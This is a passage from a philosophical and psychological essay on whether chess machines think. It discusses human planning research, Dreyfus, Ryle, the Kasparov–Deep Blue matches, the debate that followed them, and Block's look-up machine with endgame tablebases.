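Newell and Simon's theory, in which recognition guides search, is harder to apply to networks that play well without search. If a network can choose grandmaster-level moves by recognition alone, then either it plays at that level without thinking or recognition can itself be a form of thinking. The same choice arises for a human grandmaster who moves instantly.

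### Does looking further ahead make a player stronger?

De Groot's finding that masters search no deeper than experts has not held up well. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, gave players more complex positions and found that the stronger ones searched deeper and faster. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. De Groot's position may not have needed much calculation, in which case the grandmasters in his table could have searched deeper than they did.

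Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined Garry Kasparov's results when he played several masters at once and so had much less time to calculate each move. He performed at a rating of about 2646, compared with his usual 2750. They considered this a slight loss and concluded that recognition matters more than looking ahead.

A loss of 104 points is fairly large. By the Elo formula, a player performing at 2646 should score only about 35 per cent against one rated 2750. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) pointed out that such a drop would have taken the world's best player to around 60th place. They also tested whether strong players depend more on fast processes than weak players do, in which case shorter games should hurt the weaker player more. They found instead that the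 stronger player's advantage predicted the result less reliably in faster games, which suggests that slow thinking is at least as important to strong players as to weak ones. Still, Kasparov with little time was stronger than almost anyone else with plenty, which is hard to explain unless recognition plays a large role.

Extra time helps players only when deeper calculation reveals a better move, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*. They took two positions that had occurred thousands of times on Lichess. In one, Stockfish chose the same move after its shallowest search as after a search 15 half-moves deep. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time chose better moves only in the second position. In that position,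 weaker players improved greatly, while stronger ones already chose quite good moves with just one minute for the whole game, so they saw quickly much of what weaker players needed time to work out. Two positions are too few to show how often calculation matters.

Chess is so complicated that nobody has been able to infer from a person's moves how far they looked ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game still has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions. The researchers built a model that scores positions by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and searches the most promising lines of play first. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive person might. By adjusting the model to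 match a player's moves, they could estimate how far ahead that player looked and how often they overlooked a pattern.

Thirty people played the game over five sessions, and their ratings rose by 90 Elo points on average. The researchers attributed about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players did not get better at judging the value of different patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning also became deeper with practice, and judgement, which had started out worse, improved.

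These depths are inferred from a model rather than observed directly. The model's estimate of four to six moves ahead is higher than players report, and a version that stops searching sooner gives lower estimates, though they still increase with practice. When van Opheusden and colleagues tested the measure by allowing players 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, the estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as it should, but the players did not get stronger. According to the model, they also overlooked more with more time, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead.

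The best players were also better at remembering the patterns that the model uses to judge positions. The researchers suggest that a player who recognises these patterns more quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so plan further ahead. If this is right, recognition and calculation together explain skill, because better recognition helps players calculate more deeply. It is still uncertain whether chess works the same way, and the researchers expect knowledge of subtle patterns to matter more there.

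### Dreyfus and the master who added numbers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that expertise comes from intuition rather than reasoning. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, described five stages of learning a skill. Novices follow rules, such as counting the value of the pieces before an exchange. Competent players choose a plan and work out how to achieve it. Experts have met so many situations that they simply see what to do. Dreyfus allowed that grandmasters deliberate when they have time, but he thought that their deliberation depends on an intuitive grasp of the position that is not itself based on reasons. He concluded that a program built from rules could reach competence at best.

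The brothers tested this with an international master, Julio Kaplan. He played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own. The Dreyfuses argued that the adding took up all his capacity for analysis, so his moves must have come from something other than analysis.

The test is ingenious but weak. It had one subject, and his opponent was also playing too fast to calculate much, so the result shows only that any harm adding did to Kaplan's play was no greater than his usual advantage. It is also doubtful that adding would occupy the abilities he needed. De Groot thought that chess thinking is mostly non-verbal and concerns spatial relations and possible movements. A player might therefore be able to keep a running total in words while looking a move or two ahead on the board.

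*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which players chose moves while counting backwards. The counting affected experts more than novices, the opposite of what we would expect if experts did not need to reason.

Some of what Dreyfus said about expertise still holds, even though his test failed. De Groot's grandmasters saw most of what mattered without working it out. But Dreyfus's conclusion about machines applies only to programs that follow rules written by people. A policy network selects moves without applying any stated rule, which is closer to his description of an expert than of a novice.

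### Can a fast move have reasons?

In 2011, the philosopher Barbara Montero and the chess master Cory Evans replied to Dreyfus that even the intuitive part of chess is rational, because players can justify moves they made without deliberating. A grandmaster who quickly puts a knight in the centre can explain that no enemy pawn can drive it away and that it attacks a weak pawn. Kaplan, the master in Dreyfus's test, could evidently put at least some of his knowledge into words, because in the 1970s he taught one of his students a rule of thumb that was later passed on to Evans.

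Montero (2018), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argued that players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game. She relied on two small studies of chess players, players' accounts of their own games, and theoretical arguments. The accounts show that fast chess does not feel thoughtless to the players, but they could include reasons the players thought of only afterwards.

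This is also the main difficulty for Montero and Evans's earlier argument, because someone who gives a good reason for a move may not have made it for that reason. A researcher could test this by changing the position so that the reason no longer applies, for instance by adding a pawn that can drive the knight away, and seeing whether the player still makes the move when given equally little time. If the player chooses differently, the reason probably affected the original choice, whether or not it came to mind. De Groot found that players could only partly justify many good moves, which suggests that they will pass this test for some moves and not for others.

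Gobet (2012), in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, considers both views too extreme and argues that chess skill combines intuition with deliberate search. The experiments support this, but they do not settle whether the intuitive part counts as thinking. That depends on whether an intelligent act requires thought behind it.

### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle answered no in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the idea that acting intelligently takes two acts, first considering what to do and then doing it. He pointed out that people can consider well or badly. A chess player who knows a hundred maxims has to pick the one that fits the position, and may pick stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, that earlier act would need another before it, and so on, and nobody could ever begin. Some intelligent acts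 must therefore have no separate act of thought before them.

The argument does not show that people never think before they move, and de Groot's recordings show that they sometimes do. It also leaves open whether fast moves involve knowledge of facts. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people can use what they know without first contemplating it. A player may move a rook to an open file because they know rooks belong there, without rehearsing the thought, and then the regress never starts. On either view, a move can be intelligent even if the player did not deliberate.

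Ryle then used chess to explain what makes a move intelligent. On his account, a boy who has learned by watching knows how to play if he makes only permitted moves and protests when his opponent breaks a rule, even if he cannot state the rules. Being able to recite the rules is not enough if he cannot make the right moves.

Ryle also imagined a drunk player who happens to make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck if most of his other moves are illegal or pointless, he would not play it again in a similar position or approve of it in someone else's game, and he cannot say what the threat was. To settle the matter, they need to know what he could and would do in other situations, not what went through his mind at that moment.

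By Ryle's standard, a grandmaster's two-second move can be fully intelligent, and Dreyfus was wrong to infer a lack of reason from a lack of deliberation. We can also partly apply this standard to a machine. A strong engine will find good moves again in similar positions, but one built only to play has no way to describe the threat. Ryle did not say how many of his conditions a player must meet.

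### People do not all play the same way

De Groot found large differences in method even among grandmasters. Euwe organised his thinking, formed a plan and worked it out at length. Reuben Fine preferred to try out lines and see what happened. Salo Flohr relied so much on his feel for the position that he had trouble thinking aloud. De Groot could not say that any of these methods was better.

Beginners seem to look ahead only a little, but they do not choose at random. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave more than 1,000 people a selection of 121 simple board games, almost all of them new to the players. In one experiment, people judged from the rules alone how likely each side was to win. A model that looks only one step ahead and simulates a handful of games accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their average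 judgements, compared with 65 per cent for a model that searches about five moves deep.

Nobody yet has a detailed theory of how people choose chess moves that predicts what a particular player will do, as Kuperwajs and colleagues note in their 2026 review. Psychologists do know that a strong player recognises some moves at once and has to calculate others, and that the balance depends on the position, the time available and the player. So the fact that an engine chooses moves differently from people is not enough to show that it does not think. Many of a grandmaster's best moves in fast games would not count as thinking if thinking required long calculation. But if quick recognition is enough, a policy network cannot be ruled out merely because it does not search.

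## What did the defeat of the world champion prove?

Garry Kasparov played two six-game matches against Deep Blue. He won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2, and lost the second, in New York in May 1997, by 3½–2½. Most of the arguments about what a machine's victory would mean predated Deep Blue's win, which settled few of them.

### The two matches

Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match after pushing a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily take it. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He might have offered the pawn himself, because doing so broke up Black's pawns and opened the board, but he thought a computer, which mainly counts material, never would. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line until it recovered the pawn six moves later, so by its calculation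 the move sacrificed nothing. Reassured, Kasparov went back to exploiting the usual weaknesses of computers. At one point he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Deep Blue couldn't connect the new position with similar ones in its database and failed to find a good plan.

*Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a history of the 1997 rematch between Kasparov and Deep Blue, describes how Kasparov won the first game in an "anticomputer" style, preparing his attacks too indirectly for the machine to plan against them. In the second game he offered a pawn, expecting Deep Blue to take it. Deep Blue continued its own attack instead, and Kasparov resigned because he believed he could not win. The next day, people who had followed the game online showed that he could have drawn it. He began to suspect that a person had helped the machine, though he had no real evidence, and demanded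 printouts of its calculations. IBM refused to provide them until the match was over.

Three draws followed. In the last game Kasparov chose an opening he had not used since 1982. He played a move out of order on his seventh turn and resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth move.

If Kasparov had drawn the second game, with the other results unchanged, the match would have ended 3–3. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, and under the Elo formula it corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points. But later engines removed any doubt that machines can outplay the champion, so the interesting dispute is over what that implies.

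### What a win was supposed to show

In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. He thought this impossible. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar prediction ten years earlier in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He expected any program that could beat everyone at chess to be a program "of general intelligence", as the computer scientist Ernest Davis notes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought such a program might turn down a game, saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

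Both men were wrong. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry, and Davis pointed out that it could not even talk about chess. Bishops move only diagonally, so a bishop on a black square will never stand on a white one, but Deep Blue had no means of answering a question about this. A program can therefore play at the champion's level without general intelligence. That much is an ordinary empirical finding, and it refuted what well-informed people had predicted.

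Hofstadter gave up his prediction more than a year before Kasparov lost the rematch. In February 1996, just after Kasparov had won the first match, Hofstadter told a New York Times reporter, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review's version of the story, *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*). He meant that chess could be played without deep thinking, not that Kasparov was a shallow thinker. In his book he had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit, but he now ranked it below them.

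Herbert Simon, whose theory treats thinking as selective search, told the same reporter that he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. In 1957 he had predicted a computer champion within ten years, and he admitted he had not expected brute force to matter so much. But Deep Blue also had a sophisticated evaluation function and could discard useless lines of play, and he thought people combine the same methods in different proportions. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, saying that a machine that plays better chess than we do is no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than we do.

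Searle's reason was that chess is mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and so every position has a best move. Such a move does exist, but in most positions nobody can compute it, so Deep Blue had to estimate, as Kasparov did. The comparison with a calculator, which follows a procedure that guarantees the right answer, would fit the Nimotron much better. Searle also held that human intelligence requires consciousness, a separate objection that doesn't depend on how hard chess is.

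Davis thought Hofstadter had been right about something deeper than chess programs. Hofstadter's main subject was the ability to step outside a problem and look at it from a higher level, and Davis credited this ability with Kasparov's victory in 1996, when Kasparov worked out where the machine was weak. The rematch undermines this example, because Kasparov again looked at the machine from outside, picked an opening partly to get away from its preparation, and lost in 19 moves. Davis had allowed for this, arguing that a reasoner who can abstract is immeasurably more adaptable even if a machine beats it at chess. He is probably right, but if so, chess results are not good evidence of who has the ability.

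### One result and two arguments

The argument for a thinking machine is short:

1. Whatever plays chess this well thinks.
2. Deep Blue plays chess this well.
3. Therefore Deep Blue thinks.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the first two statements are true, the third must be too. For the same reason, anyone who accepts the second but is sure the third is false must reject the first, which is how Hofstadter argues. The match supplied evidence for the second statement, which both sides accept, so it could not show which side was right. People still faced Shannon's dilemma, as they had since 1950.

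Rejecting the first statement does not show that Deep Blue fails to think. A person might reject it only because nobody has established it, and have no opinion about the machine. To reject it because Deep Blue is a counterexample, we need some other reason to believe that Deep Blue doesn't think. A Time essay on the match agreed that no human could beat the champion without significant intelligence, then went straight to the conclusion that Deep Blue has no more of a mind than a flowerpot. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because a flowerpot, unlike Deep Blue, does nothing that anyone ever took for a sign of thought.

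A third response is to deny that the machine plays chess. An essay in The American Scholar argues that it "does not play chess at all", and describes chess as a game that evolved over centuries to be hard but not utterly discouraging. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had little patience with such replies. In "Higher Games", an essay for MIT Technology Review (2007), he granted that computers are never bored, embarrassed or afraid of losing respect, and that this matters when a player is deciding whether to accept a draw. Otherwise he found the best computer chess almost indistinguishable from the best human chess. We could reserve the word "play" for creatures that can be bored, but we would then need another word for what Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov, and we could still ask whether that requires thought.

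### Wings

Hofstadter and the computer scientist Drew McDermott compared machine chess to flight but drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter said that you can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because its wings don't flap.

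Hofstadter compares playing good chess to flying, and thinking to flapping, which is one way to fly. McDermott instead compares thinking itself to flying, with flapping standing for the human way of thinking. We can't use the comparison to tell who is right, because each man had already decided whether "thinking" means a result or a particular way of reaching it.

The airplane comparison favours Hofstadter in one respect. We can see that an airplane is off the ground without knowing how it got there. McDermott needs a sign of thinking that is equally easy to check, and he can't use good moves, because the dispute is about whether good moves amount to thinking.

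As further evidence, McDermott said that chess masters could read a log of Deep Blue's computations perfectly well, because machine and master "speak the same language". He said this was why IBM would not give Kasparov the logs during the match, since it would have been like letting him bug the hotel room where an opponent discussed strategy. But according to Hoekenga, when Kasparov finally received the printouts, he complained that they listed the lines Deep Blue had considered but not why it chose one. A master's notes would usually give some of the reasons. Deep Blue ultimately preferred a line because it had a higher score, and a list of moves does not show the thousands of hand-set values behind that score.

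### Blind parts

Many commentators in 1997 argued that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves, without understanding the position. McDermott wrote mainly to answer them. He argued that any explanation of intelligence will describe it in terms of smaller operations that are not themselves intelligent, because an explanation that still contained an intelligent part would not have explained anything. Each neuron in a brain presumably performs hundreds of tiny operations a second, none of them intelligent. So a system can't be judged unintelligent just because its parts are, or people would be unintelligent too.

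McDermott asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. Because the grandmaster is unaware of making these comparisons, the right position "just occurs" to them, and we call this insight. We would call a computer using the same method blind, because we could see it laboriously checking all 10,000 positions. McDermott concluded that both are intelligent if they produce essentially the same results.

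The argument answers a bad objection, made in a Washington Examiner commentary on the rematch, that computers do not reason but "simply calculate". The commentary gives an example of calculating: if I do A, and he does B, and I then do C, I will end up with position X. De Groot's masters said this sort of thing aloud, and nobody doubted that they were reasoning. There may be a good case that the machine's version is different, but this description doesn't show that, because it fits both.

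McDermott's conclusion goes further than his argument about parts, though. The parts of a pocket calculator are blind too, so a machine with blind parts may or may not be intelligent. On his account, the second computer is intelligent because it gets the same results as the grandmaster, which again assumes the first statement of the short argument, that whatever plays this well thinks.

However, he did not base his view only on chess results. He thought the essence of intelligence was breadth, or reacting creatively to a wide variety of situations, and Deep Blue could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up. Near the beginning of the article he agrees that it is "not actually intelligent", and by the end he calls it a "little bit" intelligent. In both places his reason is that Deep Blue knew a great deal about a very narrow subject.

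The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, thought two popular reactions to the match were mistaken. Alarmists saw Deep Blue as the first of an army of superhuman intellects, while deflationists saw it as an overgrown cash register. The number of possible lines in chess grows so fast that a machine cannot play well by searching them mindlessly. It has to know which ones to ignore, and Deep Blue's rules of thumb contained a lot of chess knowledge. Van Gelder defined intelligence as working out how to achieve one's goals in a certain domain. By that definition Deep Blue thinks, but only in a *formal* domain, where the rules are exact and nothing outside the board matters. It lacked the common sense people need to do the weekly shopping.

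This is the clearest of the positive cases, and van Gelder is right that the growth in possible lines rules out an exhaustive search. But a machine can cut the search down by procedures we would hesitate to call thought, such as alpha-beta pruning, which discards most of the tree by comparing numbers. The definition is also broad enough to include the Nimotron, which worked out what to do to win at Nim.

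### Did Kasparov do anything different?

Dennett argued that Kasparov's way of choosing a move was not entirely different from Deep Blue's. As far as anyone knows, he wrote, Kasparov's brain is also "a massively parallel search engine" with excellent ways of avoiding unpromising lines. He accepted that its search trees no doubt had a very different shape, because Kasparov had learned to recognise and ignore large groups of continuations that Deep Blue had to examine one by one. In Dennett's view, saying that Kasparov used intuition means only that Kasparov doesn't know how the good moves come to him.

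People also complained that Deep Blue owed its knowledge to its designers. Dennett replied that Kasparov owed much of his to players, coaches and books, which had passed on hundreds of thousands of person-years of exploration. He was interested in Bobby Fischer's proposal to shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, which would make memorised openings nearly useless. He did not claim to know whether this would hurt people or computers more. That would depend on which relied more on rote memory.

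Dennett and McDermott are both right that a player's awareness is a poor guide to what the brain is doing. But Dennett goes too far in saying that there is not yet any evidence that Kasparov's methods are very unlike Deep Blue's. The experiments on memory and planning are evidence of a difference, though they leave much unexplained. He also argues that neurons know nothing about chess, so whatever they do must be brute force "of one sort or another". In that sense every physical process is brute force, including Kasparov's thinking, so the term no longer describes anything unusual about Deep Blue.

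He wrote that the match "didn't settle any great metaphysical issue" but exposed the weakness of some common opinions, above all the belief that brains must contain something more wonderful than machinery.

### Bulldozers and alarm clocks

The linguist Noam Chomsky remarked that a computer beating a grandmaster at chess is about as interesting as a bulldozer winning a weight-lifting competition. Jack Copeland, who reports the remark in his collection of Turing's writings, largely agreed. He thought that progress in computer chess since Turing's day came much more from faster hardware than from advances in artificial intelligence, and that the projects leading to Deep Blue had taught us little or nothing about human thought.

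Chomsky's bulldozer comparison is a good reason not to be impressed by Deep Blue's win, but it gives little reason to deny that the machine thinks. A bulldozer in a weightlifting competition really does lift the weight. Its method tells us nothing about muscles, and the contest is dull because we already knew that engines are stronger than people. If chess is to thinking as the competition is to lifting, then Deep Blue thinks, in a way that tells us nothing about brains. To conclude that it doesn't think, Chomsky needs to add that the contest was only ever meant to measure something about people.

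Chomsky has given another reason, reported in Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover*. He said that a computer by itself is like a paperweight, and a program is just a complicated theory. He thought it was obvious in 1950 that a program could beat a grandmaster if enough people put in enough time, for instance if 100 grandmasters spent years on it. On this view, the designers did the thinking. That fairly describes much of Deep Blue's evaluation function, but it doesn't fit AlphaZero, whose makers gave it the rules of chess and no advice on how to play.

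Kasparov came to a similar view of the machine that beat him. In The New York Review of Books in 2010, he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is, and that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel better. He also rejected the idea that chess skill is a sign of general intelligence, although his own remark in 1989 had depended on something like it. He reported that AI researchers were pleased with the victory but dismayed by how it came about, because their predecessors had dreamed of a machine that played with human creativity and intuition.

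Kasparov's comparison of Deep Blue to an alarm clock is an exaggeration. An alarm clock goes off at the time its owner has chosen, whereas Deep Blue had to find moves in positions that nobody had foreseen. But the comparison is understandable, because Kasparov had twice taken the machine's moves for signs of something more.

### How much should a win change our minds?

A win might make it more likely that a machine thinks, even if the win doesn't prove it. How much more likely depends on how often machines would win without thinking. The numbers in the following example are invented to show how the reasoning works.

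Suppose there are 1,000 machines and that 100 of them think, so before any chess is played a machine picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being a thinker. Suppose also that half of the thinkers can beat the world champion, but only 5 per cent of the others can. That gives 50 thinking winners and 45 unthinking ones. If we now learn that our machine has won, the chance that it thinks is 50/95, or about 53 per cent. In odds, the calculation is

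(10/90) × 10 ≈ 1.11 to 1,

where the second number is how many times likelier a win is from a thinker.

Now suppose that engineers find a way of winning that needs no thought, and half of the unthinking machines use it. That gives 450 unthinking winners, so the chance that our machine thinks is 50/500, or 10 per cent again. A win is not evidence for or against thought when thinking and unthinking machines are equally likely to win.

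In 1996, Kasparov took a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue as a sign of intelligence because he thought a calculating machine would never play it. He then learned that Deep Blue could find the move by calculating six moves ahead, so the sacrifice was no longer evidence of anything more than calculation. He wondered whether the move was still intelligent if the computer had made it for completely different reasons than a human would.

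In the second case, the probability that Deep Blue was thinking falls back to 10 per cent and no further. People who said the victory showed that Deep Blue was *not* thinking were therefore also mistaken. Learning that chess can be won without thought would remove one reason to believe the machine thinks, but it would not be evidence that the machine doesn't.

The example also assumes that we can sort the machines into thinkers and non-thinkers. Simon would have said that the engineers had built a machine that thinks by searching, not that they had found a way to win without thought. He and Searle did not disagree about how Deep Blue worked or how likely it was to win, so more games would not have settled their disagreement.

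### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Before 1997 many people expected a machine's victory to be a turning point. Kasparov recalled in 2018 that the day a machine beat the strongest human was going to be "the dawn of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2018). After he lost, much of the commentary explained why the machine's win didn't count. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) describes this tendency as the *AI effect*, in which people assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it and decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds.

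Turing had expected this response in the 1952 radio discussion, where he predicted that if he explained more fully how a machine might use analogies, his listeners would only reply that a machine could no doubt do it, but that they "wouldn't call it thinking". He had made a similar point in a 1948 report, where he wrote that one person may consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second has found out the rules of its behaviour. In 1996 Kasparov first considered the machine intelligent, then changed his mind when he learned how it worked. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky compared intelligence to the "unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as we discover them.

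Gonçalves also describes the opposite error, the *ELIZA effect*, in which people imagine intelligence in a machine that has very little. It is named after a simple conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Both errors are common, so when someone changes their mind about a machine, we can't tell from that alone whether they were wrong before or are wrong now.

Not all the critics changed their standards after Deep Blue won. Gonçalves notes that Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when critics dismissed it because it is bound by rules. No machine could play a decent game at the time, so they can't have been reacting to a success. The demand for breadth is much older. Van Gelder points out that in the seventeenth century Descartes proposed telling a machine from a person by trying to hold a conversation with it and by seeing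 how many different things it could do. McDermott's complaint that Deep Blue was too narrow repeats the second of these tests, so it wasn't invented to protect human pride after the 1997 defeat.

Hofstadter did change his mind, and he had a good reason. He had treated chess as a *proxy*, or indirect test, for general intelligence because he thought that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone. Deep Blue showed that a program could do so without general intelligence. Similarly, a teacher who uses long division to test whether pupils understand arithmetic has to find another test when they bring calculators to school, but what the teacher means by understanding stays the same. Chess had always been an odd proxy anyway. Before the 1996 match, Kasparov said that he was playing to "help defend our dignity", and Time's *Can Machines Think?* replied that most of us would have very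 little dignity if it depended on chess mastery.

We can also fairly discount a skill in machines if we already discount it in animals. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, mention that pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres. We don't call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, because pigeons in general evolved the ability. Someone who says that Deep Blue's skill belongs to its designers applies much the same rule.

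A revised definition of thinking is unfair if it rules out every process we understand, as the one Turing warned against would. Someone who says "that's only search" of Deep Blue may be making this mistake. We can find out by asking what result they would accept as evidence of thinking, and whether people would pass the same test. When the forecaster Paul Saffo heard about the first match, he asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. Machines have since beaten the best human players at Go too. Another measure will do no better unless its supporters say beforehand what quality it is meant to detect, and why a machine could not pass without that quality.

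Hofstadter's revision was therefore fair as a claim about general intelligence. But Deep Blue doesn't prove his larger claim, that chess doesn't require thought. Proving that would take a machine that plays just as well and that everyone agrees is not thinking, and Simon and van Gelder both said that Deep Blue was thinking.

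## Could a machine play perfectly without thinking at all?

In 1981 a philosopher described a machine that would respond as sensibly as a person without thinking at all, and programmers have built something similar for chess endings with only a few pieces. Such machines challenge the view, natural to chess players, that anyone who can answer any move with a good one is intelligent, however the answers are produced.

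### Turing's chess test of 1948

Turing ended a 1948 report by describing an experiment. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works a "paper machine", choosing moves by following written rules with pencil and paper. C plays a game from another room against either A or the paper machine, and has to say which one he is playing. Turing thought C might find this quite difficult, and added that he had tried a less idealized version himself.

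Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, treats the experiment as a prototype of the better-known 1950 test, in which a judge puts typed questions to a hidden person or machine. He suggests that Turing wanted a weak player as judge because an expert would spot the machine too easily. It is less obvious why A, the human opponent, should be weak too. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) proposes that chess makes people ignore everything except the board and so come to resemble the machine. A simpler explanation is that the paper machine played badly, so a strong human opponent would have stood out.

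If the machine passes, we learn that C could not tell its moves from those of a weak player, which is some evidence about the moves but very little about what produced them. Turing put the experiment in a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept", where he also remarked that people can disagree about whether the same object is intelligent. He wanted B to be a chess player so that the work would go faster, but a chess player may let his own judgment influence the machine's moves, as Turing seems to have done in his recorded game against Glennie.

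A chess engine today would fail a test of whether it could pass as human because it plays too well. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, notes that a machine might need to make deliberate mistakes to pass. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter ran such a test in 2024. According to SR Research's *Case Study*, 24 players each played eight five-minute games against four kinds of opponent, including a person rated around 1100. The players often called a weakened Stockfish's moves "strange". Eisma and colleagues concluded that the test mainly measures whether an engine can find the kind of inferior moves people make.

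### Block's look-up machine

A defender of the behavioural view can drop the human judge and say that what matters is the capacity to respond sensibly, whatever the other party does. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, set out to refute this version. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He used conversation as his example:

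1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. In some of them, one party's replies are all sensible. A huge team with enough time could in principle list every conversation of this kind, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's reply, it looks for conversations that match the whole exchange so far.
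4. The machine therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type in that hour.
5. But all it does is match strings of text. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its responses.

Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy had raised the same objection briefly in 1956, as Copeland notes, but Block worked it out.

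The argument also applies to chess. A chess machine would need one stored move for each position it could face. It could ignore most of the game's history, because apart from a few rules about castling, *en passant* captures and drawn games, the best move depends only on where the pieces stand and whose turn it is.

The argument depends heavily on step 5, which Block supports with a chess story he had heard was true. Jones, who may know nothing about chess beyond how to move the pieces, plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his other game, waits for the second grandmaster's answer, plays it against the first, and so on, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones will score one point out of two, which is the result we would expect under the Elo formula from a player of about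 their strength.

Block thought a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. If Martians wrote good films and scientific papers, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds processed information differently. He ruled out only processing that is too simple, and admitted that he could not say exactly what "richness" such processing lacks. So his argument gives no reason to deny that Deep Blue thinks merely because it searched more than Kasparov did.

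### Endgame tables

For chess positions with few pieces, Block's machine exists. An *endgame table* records the result of every position with a given set of pieces, assuming that both sides play perfectly. Programmers generate it backwards:

1. List every position with, say, a king and rook against a king.
2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. Mark a position as won if the side to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent.
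4. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they add nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables have to be built first. Promotions also affect the order, because a pawn that reaches the far side becomes another piece.

According to revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set of seven-piece tables after five months of computing. The set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions. Together with the smaller tables, it covers every position with seven pieces or fewer, counting kings, except rare ones in which a player can still castle.

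To play from the tables, a program looks up the position after each legal move and picks a move that keeps the best result, without considering the opponent's reply. It can't turn a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss, although it may not take the shortest route to checkmate. In one position White can force a winning capture, but only after 1,034 half-moves. No grandmaster could hope to find that line, and under tournament rules a player could claim a draw long before the end, after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

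Tables for eight-piece positions are much harder to build. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set, restricted mainly to positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. One of these positions arose in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that a single bishop move to the corner would have held the draw, but the table gives that move at once, without explanation.

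Few people would say that a program thinks when it looks up a stored result. So a machine can play perfectly without thinking, at least when there are seven or fewer pieces on the board.

### A table for the whole game

John Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, estimates the total without listing every position. He devised a way to number a set of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that includes every legal one. He then drew two million at random and, with other programmers' help, worked out which could arise in a real game. About 5.5 per cent could, which gives an estimate of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

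The seven-piece tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits for each position. If a table for all of chess compressed equally well, it would need

4.8 × 10⁴⁴ × 0.35 / 8 ≈ 2 × 10⁴³ bytes.

| Pieces on the board | Legal positions | Size of table |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 18.4 terabytes (complete) |
| 8, partial set | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | about 69 terabytes (complete) |
| 8, all | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |
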